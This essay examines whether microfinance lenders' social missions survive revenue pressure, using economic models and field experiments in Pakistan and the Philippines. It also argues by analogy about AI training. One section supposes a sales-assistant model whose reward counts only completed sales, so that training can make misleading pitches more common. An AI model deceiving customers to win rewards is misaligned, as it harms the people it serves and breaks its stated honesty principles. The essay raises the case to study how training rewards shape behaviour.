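# Whether Stated Missions Survive Rewards for Revenue: Evidence from Microfinance and Its Bearing on AI Training

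## Missions, revenue and the case of microfinance

Microfinance is the business of making small loans, and sometimes offering savings accounts or insurance, to people whom ordinary banks do not serve. Many borrowers work for themselves, in a market stall or a one-person workshop, and have nothing that a bank would accept as security. The lenders are called microfinance institutions. *Microcredit Interest Rates and Their Determinants* (Rosenberg, Gaul and colleagues, 2013) lists village banks, nonprofit agencies, cooperatives, finance companies, licensed banks and government programs among them. Many of these lenders state a social mission such as reducing poverty, and most depend heavily on the interest their borrowers pay. That makes them hybrid organizations, which pursue a social mission and support themselves by selling something.

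Hybrids raise the general question of which goal governs an organization's actions when it states one goal but its income depends on another. Microfinance is a good place to look for an answer because its lenders have operated for some forty years and more than a thousand have reported their accounts to a common database. Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same question when they write principles for a model to follow, then train it on scores that may measure something else.

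### Why a small loan is an expensive loan

Any conflict between mission and revenue in microfinance starts with the cost of making small loans. CGAP's *Making Sense of Microcredit Interest Rates* (2002) illustrates this. (CGAP, the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, is a consortium of aid donors housed at the World Bank.) Suppose a lender spends $25 to make and collect a loan. That is 0.25 percent of a $10,000 loan but 25 percent of a $100 loan. A borrower who takes $100 for three months at 6 percent a month pays $12.23 in interest, which covers less than half of the $25. The lender also has to pay for the money it lent and for the loans that go bad.

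A lender in this position can raise its rates, cut its costs or find a donor to cover the gap. It can also make larger loans, which usually means lending to people who are less poor. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch (2017), in *The Microfinance Business Model*, compared lenders using their accounts from 2005 to 2009. The median nonprofit spent 18 cents on operations per dollar lent, while the median commercial microfinance bank, which made much larger loans, spent 11 cents. Nonprofits also charged more, an average of 28 percent a year after inflation compared with 22 percent at commercial banks, so the poorest customers tended to pay the most.

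Microfinance researchers use "outreach" to describe whom a lender reaches. Breadth of outreach is the number of borrowers, and depth is how poor they are. Researchers usually estimate depth from average loan size, often divided by national income per person, assuming that poorer people borrow less, though loan size is only a rough measure of poverty.

### From nonprofit lenders to private capital

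Lending to the poor had a bad reputation before microfinance. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments and aid agencies put large sums into state-run lenders that offered farmers cheap credit. *Where to Microfinance?* (Woller, Dunford and Woodworth) reports that wealthy interests captured many of the loans, repayment was abysmal, donors eventually stopped paying and almost all of the lenders failed.

Grameen Bank began in Bangladesh in 1976 as a project of the economist Muhammad Yunus, who turned it into a bank in 1983. It lent without collateral, on the assumption that very poor people can manage their own finances. The Nobel Prize organization's profile, *Grameen Bank*, credits it with inspiring similar lenders in over one hundred countries. To encourage repayment without collateral, many of these lenders made members of a small group responsible for one another's debts or refused future loans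 to borrowers who defaulted.

Most microfinance lenders were nonprofits until the mid-1990s, according to Lieberman's *The Growth and Commercial Evolution of Microfinance* (2020). An important exception was Bank Rakyat Indonesia, a state-owned bank that used its customers' deposits to make small loans at a profit through some 3,000 village units. It became a model for what donors came to call financial self-sufficiency, meaning that a lender's revenue covers all its costs without gifts. The World Bank and eight other donors founded CGAP in 1995, and it soon began to define good practice for the field.

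Microfinance then commercialized, moving from grants and nonprofit status to earned revenue, private capital and often shareholder ownership. In 1993 the Bolivian nonprofit Prodem obtained a full banking license for what became BancoSol. CGAP's *Commercialization and Mission Drift* (2001) reported that by 1999 regulated institutions supplied 74 percent of the money lent to Latin American microenterprises and reached 53 percent of the borrowers. Five years earlier they had reached almost none. Private money then came in quickly. Lieberman cites a study of 71 commercial lenders whose combined loans grew from $1.5 billion to almost $5 billion over three years in the mid-2000s. He also stresses that donors had first spent several billion dollars on the experiments that made the business attractive to investors. In the 2004–2011 data that Rosenberg and colleagues analyzed, for-profit lenders were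 a minority of institutions but served most of the borrowers.

### Welfarists and institutionalists

By the late 1990s the field had split over whether this was good news. Woller and colleagues call themselves welfarists but set out the opposing, institutionalist case at length. Estimates at the time put the number of potential borrowers at 100 to 200 million and demand at $12.5 billion by 2005, against about $2.5 billion in outstanding loans. Institutionalists argue that donors could not supply the difference and that they follow fashions. Private investors could supply it, but they fund only well-run, profitable lenders. In their view, a lender that wants to reach most of the poor therefore has to charge enough to cover its costs, and a small program devoted to the very poorest does not noticeably reduce world poverty.

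Institutionalists also claimed that borrowers care more about getting a loan at all than about its price. CGAP said so explicitly in its 2002 brief, pointing to moneylenders who charge more than 10 percent a month and still find customers. Supporters of the approach could also cite Compartamos, a Mexican lender that funded its rapid expansion after 2000 largely from retained profits (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch 2009, *Microfinance Meets the Market*).

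Welfarists give more weight to depth than to breadth. They do not oppose efficiency, and most would like lenders to cover more of their costs, but they deny that a lender must cover all of them to fulfill its mission. Their main fear is that managers under pressure to make a lender profitable quickly will prefer customers who look creditworthy over the poorest, and towns over the countryside, because those loans bring higher returns. Ghosh and Van Tassel formalized this concern in *A Model of Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (2008). In their model, lenders at first depend on donors who share the aim of reducing poverty. Then a funder who cares about profit enters and makes lenders compete for money. Because lending to the poorest yields lower returns, even a lender that still cares about the poor has to consider moving some of its lending toward larger, more profitable loans if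 it wants the new funds.

Much of the dispute is about whether lenders face a trade-off between making a profit and serving the poor. Jonathan Morduch, in *The Microfinance Schism* (2000), found that neither logic nor the available evidence supported the "win-win" view, popular in the 1990s, that the practices that made a lender profitable also served the poor best. He did credit this view with energizing the movement and discouraging a repeat of earlier mistakes.

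Later data weakened the case for the strong institutionalist position. *What Win-Win Lost* (Morduch and Ogden, 2024) describes SafeSave, a lender in the slums of Dhaka that raised its rate from 2 to 3 percent a month. Demand for loans fell by more than half over the long term and revenue dipped, which showed that poor borrowers did care about price. Self-sufficiency was also rarer than it looked. In the 2017 study by Cull and colleagues, lenders with an accounting profit served about two-thirds of borrowers. That share fell to 36 percent when the researchers counted each lender's cheap or free capital at the local market price, so most borrowers used lenders that still relied partly on subsidy.

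That does not prove the welfarists right. The lenders in the 2009 data had 80.1 million borrowers in total, far more than donor-funded village programs had ever reached. Nor did profit take a growing share of borrowers' interest payments as microfinance commercialized. Rosenberg and colleagues found that this share fell from about a fifth in 2004 to less than a tenth in 2011. Morduch and Ogden themselves still accept the old case against very cheap credit. They want donors to acknowledge the subsidies that exist and target them better.

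Practitioners still describe the problem in similar terms. Andrée Simon of the lender FINCA, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, calls the work a "knife's edge exercise" because a lender can lose its commercial funders by earning too little, or its intended impact by focusing too much on profit. FINCA has an interest here, since Simon's remedy includes more donor money, but the financial pressure is real. Global development aid fell by a record 23 percent in 2025.

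### What counts as drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's activities away from its stated mission, while the statement stays the same. *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) tests the usual worry in microfinance, that lenders increasingly serve customers who are better off than their original ones. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) uses a stricter definition, in which drift occurs when a lender finds it profitable to reach better-off people without bank accounts and crowds out poor clients in the process.

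The crowding out matters because loans can also grow for two innocent reasons. One is progressive lending, in which a borrower repays a small loan and qualifies for a bigger one, perhaps to fund a growing business. CGAP judged in a 2001 study that a typical lender's average loan could double or triple this way without the lender excluding anyone. The other is cross-subsidy, in which a lender takes on better-off customers because the profit on their loans pays for more loans to the poor.

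An invented example shows how alike these can look. A lender has 1,000 poor borrowers with loans of $100 each, and some years later its average loan is $260. The same 1,000 people may have prospered and now borrow $260 each. The lender may instead have added 1,000 better-off customers who borrow $500 each, and used the profit to raise the number of poor borrowers to 1,500, still at $100 each. Or it may have replaced 400 of its poor borrowers with 400 customers who borrow $500 each. The average is $260 in all three cases, but only the third is drift.

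Armendáriz and Szafarz use a small model to show why mission drift is hard to distinguish from cross-subsidy. A lender has a fixed budget and faces a net cost of *p* for serving a poor client and *b* for serving a better-off one. A parameter δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the lender values reaching a better-off client relative to a poor one. If δ is 0, the lender serves better-off clients only when *b* is negative, meaning they bring in more than they cost, which is pure cross-subsidy. If δ is 1, the lender cares only about the number of clients and serves whichever group costs less. For values in between, and a positive *b*, the lender turns to better-off clients whenever *b*/δ is less than *p*. An outsider can see the loans but not δ. Even without a profit-seeking funder of the kind in Ghosh and Van Tassel's account, a lender in this model that tries to maximize the number of people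 it reaches can leave the poor behind if they cost enough more to serve.

Whether larger loans count as drift depends on the lender's original mission. Many of the older Latin American lenders set out to create jobs in small businesses and never promised to reach the poorest, so CGAP's 2001 study did not count their larger loans as drift. Of the ten largest microfinance institutions in Armendáriz and Szafarz's list, only four named poverty reduction as their main mission. Epstein and Yuthas (2010), in *Mission impossible*, distinguish drift from mission diffusion, where a lender loses focus by trying several approaches to poverty and answering to too many interested parties. They attribute drift to commercialization and think it almost impossible for lenders to stay on mission. Serrano-Cinca et al. are less pessimistic and consider the debate still open, with good evidence that particular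 lenders abandoned their missions but reason to doubt that the industry as a whole did.

### Stated principles and training rewards in AI

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Its developer first adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, until the model predicts a very large body of existing text well. At that stage it can imitate an honest adviser or a swindler. Further training narrows the range of characters it imitates, and many developers guide that training with stated principles, the written rules or values they say the model should follow.

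Writing the principles down does not change the model. A developer can put them at the start of every conversation, which influences the answers without changing the parameters. The developer can also train the model to imitate sample answers that fit the principles, or score the model's own answers for how well they fit and train on the scores.

Training on scores is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, usually many times. A person, a second model or an automatic check gives each attempt a number, the training reward, and an algorithm changes the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. In symbols, let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to task x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. Training tries to raise

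J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

the average reward over the tasks and over the model's own answers. In a basic version, each step moves θ in the direction (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where b is the average score on the task. An answer that beats the average becomes more probable, and one that falls short becomes less so.

In this formula, the stated principles matter only as far as r depends on them. Suppose a model works as a sales assistant under a principle of never misleading customers, and its reward is 1 for a completed sale and 0 otherwise. Honest and misleading pitches that end in a sale earn the same reward. If misleading pitches succeed more often, training will tend to make them more common. If a grader also reads each conversation and deducts points for deception, the same algorithm can make them less common. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behavior,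 which helps preserve both honest habits and bad ones.

The question of whether a mission survives applies both to the model under training and to the company that trains it. For the model, the stated principles correspond to the mission and the training reward to the revenue. Several of the largest AI developers state missions about safety or the benefit of humanity while selling access to their models and raising money from investors, which makes them hybrids in the same sense as a microfinance bank. The company chooses the reward, so commercial pressure on its managers can affect the model through that choice. But a company that holds firmly to its mission may still choose a reward that measures the wrong thing and end up with a model that breaks its principles. A company may also keep rewarding honesty even if it cares mostly about revenue, because its customers will pay for it.

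## Why a measured reward can displace an unrewarded goal

A loan officer usually has several goals, which may include finding new borrowers, collecting repayments, running village meetings and looking for households that other lenders ignore. The lender can measure repayments exactly but can only guess how well the officer does the rest. If it pays for repayments, the officer has a reason to neglect the other work. Economists call this the multitasking problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the classic treatment.

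### How pay directs attention

In earlier models, the worker has a single task, and the employer pays a bonus to get more effort, limiting it only because it exposes the worker to bad luck. Economists therefore struggled to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when their employers can measure output well. When a worker has several tasks, pay also affects how they divide their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the tests, so they preferred a fixed wage.

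The opponents are right in one case that Holmstrom and Milgrom analyze. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not how much care goes into the job. An hour spent on speed is exactly as tiring as an hour spent on care, and a job done with no care is worth nothing. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the contractor to spend all their time on speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee. This result assumes that people do some work without a bonus. The contractor enjoys working up to a point and, within that limit, will divide the time as the homeowner asks.

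The evidence available in 1991 was circumstantial. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than use independent agents where they found it hard to measure what each person sold. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. Both patterns fit the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two different explanations for the electronics pattern.

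### A worked example

The contractor switches completely because the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. A milder version, close to one in Ghatak (2026), in *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, shows displacement happening by degrees. A loan officer chooses an amount of revenue effort, *a*, and an amount of mission effort, *b*, to make this total as large as possible:

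wa + mb − ½a² − ½b² − kab.

Here *w* is the reward for each unit of revenue effort, and *m* is how much the officer personally values each unit of mission effort. The squared terms mean that each kind of work gets more tiring as the officer does more of it. In the last term, *k* sets how much the two kinds of work compete. If *k* is 0, revenue work does not make mission work harder, and if *k* is close to 1, both draw on the same limited energy.

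At the officer's best choice, a little more of either effort brings exactly as much as it costs. For revenue effort this means w = a + kb, and for mission effort it means m = b + ka. Substituting a = w − kb into the second equation gives

b = (m − kw)/(1 − k²).

With m = 1 and k = 0.5, the officer puts 0.67 into each kind of work when the reward *w* is 1. At a reward of 1.5, mission effort falls to 0.33 and revenue effort rises to 1.33. At a reward of 2, mission effort is 0 and revenue effort is 2. The officer still cares about the mission as much as before, so a survey of staff values would show no change even though the mission work had stopped. Mission effort reaches 0 only when *w* equals m/k, so a more devoted officer keeps doing mission work at higher rewards. An officer with m = 2 would still put 1.33 into the mission at a reward of 2.

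A lender that depends on interest income can't easily abolish the reward. With *w* at 0 and no instructions from the employer, the officer in the example would do one unit of mission work and no revenue work, so the lender has to compromise. Suppose it values a unit of revenue effort at *V* and a unit of mission effort at *U*, and the officer is indifferent to risk. The general formula in Holmstrom and Milgrom then reduces to a best reward of V − kU. With V = 2 and U = 1, the lender should pay 1.5, which is less than the 2 that revenue effort is worth to it. If it values mission effort at 4, it should pay nothing for revenue, even if it can measure revenue perfectly.

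The problem comes from the missing measure rather than from having two goals. Giné, Mansuri and Shrestha (2018) show in *Mission and the Bottom Line* that an employer who can reward both results should pay for each according to its value to the employer. The pay then needs no further correction for competition between the tasks, because the loan officer already takes it into account. Where the employer cannot measure the mission, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. They admit that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide work this way. For example, a loan officer who visits borrowers at home may learn about their poverty and their ability to repay in the same conversation.

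### When mission work also brings in revenue

So far, mission work has earned the lender nothing. But regular village meetings might make members more likely to repay, which is an example of a spillover, the effect that work on one goal has on the results for another. Let each unit of mission effort add *t* to revenue, so that the reward pays for a + tb. A unit of mission effort is now worth m + wt to the officer, and the same steps as before give

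b = (m + wt − kw)/(1 − k²).

The reward now enters the formula as w(t − k). As long as the officer does some of both kinds of work, raising the reward reduces mission effort only if *t* is less than *k*. This table shows mission effort for m = 1 and k = 0.5:

| Spillover *t* | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1.5 | Reward of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
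| 0.75 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.00 |

When *t* equals *k*, the extra revenue from mission work exactly offsets the pull of the reward, and mission effort stays at 1.33. When *t* is greater than *k*, a higher reward for revenue increases mission work. In these terms, the "win-win" view of the 1990s assumed that *t* is at least as large as *k* in microfinance, while the welfarists suspected that *t* is smaller than *k* for the poorest clients.

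Revenue work can also harm the mission directly, so mission results can fall even when mission effort stays the same. Giné and colleagues give the example of strict debt collection, which can discourage members who are behind on their loans from coming to meetings. Suppose each unit of revenue effort lowers the mission result by 0.25 and the officer ignores this harm. With t = k = 0.5, raising the reward from 1 to 2 leaves mission effort at 1.33 but raises revenue effort from 0.33 to 1.33, so the mission result drops from 1.25 to 1.00.

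When a mission declines under a loan bonus, an outsider cannot tell whether officers ran out of energy for it or whether the loan work itself harmed it. Giné and colleagues propose distinguishing these explanations by comparing a bonus for lending results with a bonus for mission results. If the tasks only compete for effort, neither bonus should help the goal it does not reward. In their model, a loan bonus can hurt the mission while a mission bonus improves lending, but only if mission work helps lending and loan work either harms the mission or has no effect on it.

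### When the reward changes the worker

The worked example treats *m* as fixed, but many psychologists and economists have argued that payment can weaken a person's own wish to do something. They call this the crowding out of motivation. Ghatak cites a well-known study in which day-care centers began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased.

Crowding out makes displacement worse. Suppose each unit of reward lowers *m* by *c*, starting from a value of *m₀*. Without a spillover, mission effort becomes

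b = (m₀ − (k + c)w)/(1 − k²).

With m₀ = 1, k = 0.5 and c = 0.25, a reward of 1 reduces mission effort to 0.33, compared with 0.67 when c = 0. Mission work stops at a reward of 1.33 rather than 2. A spillover would have to reach k + c, or 0.75, to keep the reward from reducing mission effort. A bonus for mission work could have the same effect if being paid for the work makes it feel like just another task.

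It is unclear how often incentives crowd out intrinsic motivation. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, early studies often found crowding out, but more recent work finds that incentives frequently succeed in encouraging prosocial behavior. The review gives more weight to the risk that people will drop one worthwhile activity for another that pays, which is the multitasking problem and requires no change in motivation. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (2014), a meta-analysis of forty years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. It concluded that the two do not necessarily conflict, which is reassuring about motivation but less so for a lender whose mission depends on work whose quality it cannot measure.

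The difference between displacement and crowding out matters most when a reward ends. In the basic model, mission effort recovers as soon as *w* falls, whereas lost motivation may not come back. Lasting loss of motivation is a common worry about paying landowners to conserve nature. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes earlier research on such payments as mixed. Reinforcement learning is an extreme case because the training reward works only by changing the model, and that change remains after the reward ends.

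The basic model also leaves out hiring. Besley and Ghatak (2017), in *Profit with purpose*, argue that when an organization cannot measure its social benefits, it can balance profit and purpose by choosing managers who care about the purpose (those with a high *m* in the notation above). In separate work on how motivation changes over time, Besley and Ghatak find that limiting bonus pay strengthens the incentive to become a motivated worker. Ghatak describes a related model in which new employees arrive selfish and pick up motivation from colleagues. An organization that starts with enough motivated staff keeps its mission indefinitely, while one that starts with too few may never adopt it, even if doing so would be more profitable in the long run.

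Hiring also complicates the evidence, because devoted staff need smaller bonuses to work hard, as Ghatak shows. Small bonuses and strong missions would therefore tend to occur together even if bonuses did no harm, so a simple comparison of lenders cannot establish whether bonuses weaken missions.

### The choice facing a whole lender

A lender can move away from the poor even if no employee receives a bonus. Armendáriz and Szafarz begin with a case in which the usual explanation, the high cost of small loans, would not cause this shift. If all clients were alike, a lender trying to reach as many people as possible on a fixed budget would make the smallest loans it could. Higher costs per loan would reduce the number of loans, but the lender would gain nothing by making them larger.

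A lender is under pressure to leave poor clients when better-off ones cost less to serve. Suppose it has $12,000 to spend, and after repayments a poor client costs it $200 and a better-off client $120. It can reach 60 poor clients or 100 better-off ones. Its choice depends on δ, the weight it gives a better-off client relative to a poor one. If δ is 0.5, the 100 better-off clients count as 50 and the lender stays with the poor. If δ is 0.7, they count as 70 and it switches. The threshold is 0.6, the ratio of the two costs. So a lender that cares more about the poor will still abandon them if the cost gap is large enough to outweigh that preference.

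The cost gap also depends on location. In a thinly populated region where a poor client costs $300, the same budget reaches only 40 of them, and the lender with a δ of 0.5 switches to better-off clients even though its values haven't changed. Only a lender with a δ of 0 would keep serving poor clients however large the gap.

The local mix of clients also affects what looks like drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz cite estimates that about 31 percent of the world's poor lived in South Asia and 8 percent in Latin America, where average incomes were roughly three times as high. A Latin American lender may run out of poor people it can reach, then grow by adding better-off clients without dropping anyone. Among the ten largest lenders, the four that named poverty reduction as their main mission had an average loan of about $175 in 2007, compared with $1,065 for the other six. As a share of national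 income per person, using 2006 figures, the averages were about 25 and 35 percent, so much of the apparent difference in mission was a difference in national income.

A switch to better-off clients counts as drift only if the lender had promised to serve the poor. The model leaves out interest rates, competition and change over time, and its lenders switch all at once when they cross a threshold. Real lenders often serve both groups and change gradually, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size.

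### Drift when everyone involved is pro-poor

Most lenders also answer to a funder. In Ghosh and Van Tassel's model, drift comes from a funder who wants profit, but *When Pro-Poor Microcredit Institutions Favor Richer Borrowers* (Biancini, Ettinger and Venet, 2021) shows that it can happen when the funder and the lender are both pro-poor. In that paper's model, the two agree on the ideal share of money for better-off borrowers, *x\**, and differ only in how much they care about reaching it.

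Better-off borrowers repay *g* more per dollar lent than poor ones. Screening projects carefully also raises repayments by *d* per dollar, at a cost to the lender of *s*. The funder sees total repayments but not the screening or the mix of borrowers, so it can only demand a certain total. The lender can meet that demand by screening carefully or by lending to better-off borrowers. This is moral hazard, in which one party's hidden choices affect what the other gets.

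The lender's concern for the ideal mix has weight β and the funder's has weight λ. When screening is worth its cost, the funder would like the better-off share to be

x\* + (1 − x\*)²g/(2λ).

Before it does any costly screening, however, the lender will raise that share to

x\* + (1 − x\*)²gs/(2βd).

Suppose both consider a better-off share of 20 percent ideal. Better-off borrowers repay 20 cents more per dollar, and careful screening adds 10 cents at a cost of 8. With λ = 0.64 and β = 0.256, the funder would choose a share of 30 percent, departing somewhat from the ideal to get more money. To get careful screening, it has to tolerate 40 percent. It could instead demand a smaller total and get its preferred mix with no screening, but with these numbers it would lose more.

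Hidden effort causes this extra drift only when the lender is sufficiently less committed than the funder. With a more committed lender, the funder can get both the screening and the mix of borrowers it wants. Biancini and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that the problem is worse where funders have little reliable information, as in parts of Africa, and where many lenders seek profit, as in Latin America. They also describe an earlier model by Aubert, de Janvry and Sadoulet in which the same problem arises between a lender that wants to serve the poor and loan officers who do not share that concern. If the lender cannot afford to monitor the officers, it may have to pay them for repayments, which draws them toward richer borrowers.

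### What the evidence can test

If drift occurs mainly because loan work and mission work compete for staff effort, a larger loan bonus should reduce mission work among the same staff, especially where that work does little for repayment. Mission work should recover when the bonus ends. If the bonus instead crowds out motivation, staff should report less of it, and mission work may stay low afterward. Where mission work strongly improves repayment, a mission bonus should raise repayment too. Giné and colleagues tested several of these predictions by randomly assigning bonuses at a Pakistani nonprofit, which avoids the problem that different lenders may hire different kinds of staff.

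If Armendáriz and Szafarz are right, mission drift should be most common among lenders for whom poor clients are expensive to reach compared with better-off ones, and it should appear as a fall in the number of poor clients rather than just a rise in average loan size. If hidden effort is the cause, drift should be worse among weakly committed lenders whose funders can see little of their work, and it should shrink when those funders get better information about who the borrowers are.

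## What lending staff did when paid for loans or for the mission

Economists have run two experiments at lenders, one at a Pakistani nonprofit and the other at two Philippine banks. They gave some existing staff, chosen at random, a different pay scheme or a reminder of the mission. A third experiment involved Pakistani health workers, who make no loans but, like lending staff, have many duties that their employer struggles to observe.

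### Two bonuses at a Pakistani nonprofit

Giné and colleagues studied the National Rural Support Program (NRSP), a nonprofit that organized poor villagers into community groups, typically of 15 people, that met to save, attend training and work on local projects. NRSP also lent money to group members. It had borrowed much of that money, so it needed repayments to survive.

NRSP's field assistants started groups and attended their meetings, and they also screened loan applicants and visited late payers at home. They earned a flat salary of about 3,000 rupees ($50) a month. By 2005 NRSP had moved most of them from its main branches to village offices, where supervisors could no longer watch them directly. Its managers wanted to try performance pay, but they also worried that rapid growth in lending was weakening the groups.

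Giné and colleagues randomly assigned NRSP's 35 field units, which had 162 assistants, to three pay schemes. Nine units got a credit bonus, 15 got a social bonus and 11 kept the flat salary. Either bonus could raise an assistant's monthly pay by up to 20 percent.

Assistants qualified for the credit bonus by reaching a target number of active loans. Its size then depended on the share of installments that borrowers paid in full by the 20th of the month, and it fell to zero if that share was 95 percent or less. Assistants qualified for the social bonus by reaching targets for new groups and for members who saved at meetings. Its size then depended on attendance, with the largest bonus at 85 percent and none below 65 percent, though these thresholds were lower at harvest time. The bonuses ran for 15 months, and assistants did not know when they would end.

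The table shows average results for assistants on flat pay and the estimated effect of each bonus.

| Outcome | Flat pay | Credit bonus | Social bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active loans per assistant | 118.8 | +24.1 | +9.4 |
| Installments paid by the 20th | 71.6% | +8.4 points | −2.0 points |
| New groups per month | 0.38 | +0.28 | +0.23 |
| Members saving at meetings | 69.9% | −12.7 points | −3.0 points |
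| Attendance at meetings | 77.7% | −10.5 points | −2.7 points |
| Groups meeting more than once a month | 42.2% | −19.4 points | −4.0 points |

The credit bonus improved the two results it paid for, but it did not increase the amount of new lending. Repayment by the end of the month was already about 96 percent and did not change, so the bonus's main effect on repayment was to make borrowers pay a little earlier.

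Meanwhile, Giné and colleagues' index of group quality, which combines six measures, fell by 0.38 standard deviations under the credit bonus. (A standard deviation measures how much assistants typically differ from one another.) If the bonus had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The gains in lending are less certain, since gaps of that size would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time.

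Assistants with the social bonus started 59 percent more groups than those on flat pay, and their lending did not suffer. But savings and attendance did not improve, even though the bonus paid for both. The best evidence that the social bonus helped villagers comes from interviews with 1,691 group members five months after the bonuses ended. In groups run by assistants on flat pay, 14 percent of members said they now bought farm supplies or sold crops together more often. The share was 7 percentage points higher under the social bonus, and members in those groups were also 13 points more likely to say they turned to group leaders for advice more often than before.

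Those interviews covered the groups of only 57 assistants. They showed no harm from the credit bonus, so the claim that it damaged the groups depends on meeting records, which supervisors had checked through random visits.

### Why only the credit bonus did harm

The social bonus, which rewarded group work, also seems to have improved lending among assistants who worked mostly alone. Their scores on an index of lending performance rose by 0.30 standard deviations, about the same as under the credit bonus. Lending should not have improved if loan work and group work had only competed for the assistants' time.

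In their 2018 working paper, Giné and colleagues concluded that work on the mission also helped lending, but that strict debt collection harmed the mission. Before the experiment, more than 90 percent of assistants had said that work such as holding regular meetings made members more creditworthy. They argued that assistants could damage a group by collecting debts more strictly, even if they spent no less time on the group.

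In the more cautious version published in 2022, Giné and colleagues say that the results fit either spillovers or prosocial behavior, meaning that staff do some mission work because they care about it. A loan bonus can draw these staff away from mission work they were doing unpaid. A social bonus does less harm to lending if they were already doing little loan work beyond the minimum. The improvement in lending among assistants who worked alone favors spillovers, but a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten.

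Among assistants who worked mostly in teams, about half of the total, those on the social bonus had lending results 0.27 standard deviations lower than those on flat pay, and the quality of their groups was 0.18 standard deviations lower. Neither result is statistically clear by itself, but there is a statistically clear difference in lending between teams and people working alone.

Giné and colleagues suspect free riding. The bonus depended on the team's joint results, and attendance depends so much on the villagers that nobody could easily tell which colleague had slacked off. They also had the assistants play a game in which each received real money from an anonymous colleague and could send some back. Among those who worked in teams, the social bonus more than doubled the share who kept everything. Supervisors or assistants also broke up some of the teams.

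The social bonus also seems to have reduced motivation. Giné and colleagues asked assistants whether helping people was the best part of the job, whether they identified with NRSP's mission and whether they found the work important. An average of 43 percent of assistants on flat pay gave the motivated answer. The figure was 17 percentage points lower under the social bonus and 6 points lower under the credit bonus, though the 6-point difference could easily be due to chance.

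The credit bonus harmed the groups while barely changing what assistants said they cared about, so crowding out does not explain the damage. This is similar to the worked example, where the officer stops doing mission work but keeps the same values. The social bonus lowered assistants' motivation, but they still started more groups. The experiment cannot show whether their motivation recovered after the bonuses ended, because the survey took place in the last month of the bonuses.

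The 2022 paper concludes that an organization that cares about both goals should prefer flat wages if it cannot reward the mission. This extends Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about the homeowner and the contractor to a lender whose staff damage the mission when paid for loans. NRSP could reward the mission because it had figures on attendance and savings, but soon after the experiment it stopped collecting the data needed for the social bonus.

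### An appeal to the mission at two Philippine banks

A lender can try persuading its staff instead of changing how it pays them. *Dangers of a Double-Bottom Line* (Karlan, Osman and Zinman, 2018) tested this at two family-owned, for-profit banks, one around Manila and the other in rural northern Luzon. Both banks advertised a social purpose, and their managers wanted more poor borrowers without giving up profit. Loan officers could earn a bonus for making enough new loans and keeping late payments low, but they earned nothing extra for reaching the poor.

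In 2010 the banks introduced an electronic loan application with ten added questions about the applicant's household, such as how many children and television sets it had. Lenders use the answers to estimate how likely a household is to be poor. All 27 officers who handled small loans, across 20 branches, used the same form.

The experiment varied only what trainers told officers about the questions during their software training. In ten randomly chosen branches, trainers told 12 officers that the questions would help them find poor applicants and appealed to the bank's mission of helping the poor. They also assured these officers that poor applicants who passed the bank's other checks were no more likely to default, so lending to them should not threaten anyone's bonus. Trainers told the 15 officers in the other branches only that the questions were "additional household information."

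Over the next two years, the officers who heard the appeal brought in an average of 57 applicants each, compared with 45 for the other officers. Only about 0.9 of the 57 were likely to be poor, compared with 0.3 of the 45, and neither difference is statistically clear. The applicants brought in by officers who heard the appeal were clearly better off than the others, with incomes roughly 43 percent higher (0.36 log points) and assets roughly 72 percent higher (0.54 log points). More of their loans were also in default at the end of the study, 15.6 percent compared with 12.2 percent. Officers lost their bonus if more than 5 percent of their portfolio was at risk, so the extra defaults probably cost some of them money.

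Because there were so few officers, some of these results are much less certain than others. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on defaults runs from 0.1 to 8.9 points, and Karlan and colleagues calculate that their experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 4.2 points or more. For the number of poor applicants, the interval runs from 0.4 fewer per officer to 1.5 more. The appeal may have brought in slightly more poor applicants, but even at the top of that range, poor people would still be a very small share of all applicants. The increases in income and assets are much harder to attribute to chance.

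In the experiment, an appeal failed to start mission work that the banks' pay did not reward. This differs from a mission giving way, because there was hardly any lending to the poor to lose. The officers who heard no appeal found about one poor applicant for every three officers in two years.

Karlan and colleagues had not expected these results, so they surveyed the banks' loan officers two years after the study period ended. Of the 68 who answered, 93 percent gave pay or interesting work as their main reason for joining the bank, and only three chose local development or welfare. Three-quarters thought their job was more like bank work than charity work. On average, officers believed that poorer borrowers were less profitable and benefited slightly less from a loan. In the banks' records, however, applicants' poverty scores did not predict default among the 979 loans in the study, which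 contradicts the belief about profit.

Karlan and colleagues speculate that the officers who heard the appeal misused the questions, treating signs of poverty as signs of a bad risk. That could explain why they brought in richer applicants. Defaults may then have risen because wealth was a poor guide to risk, or because the officers took on more borrowers than they could keep track of.

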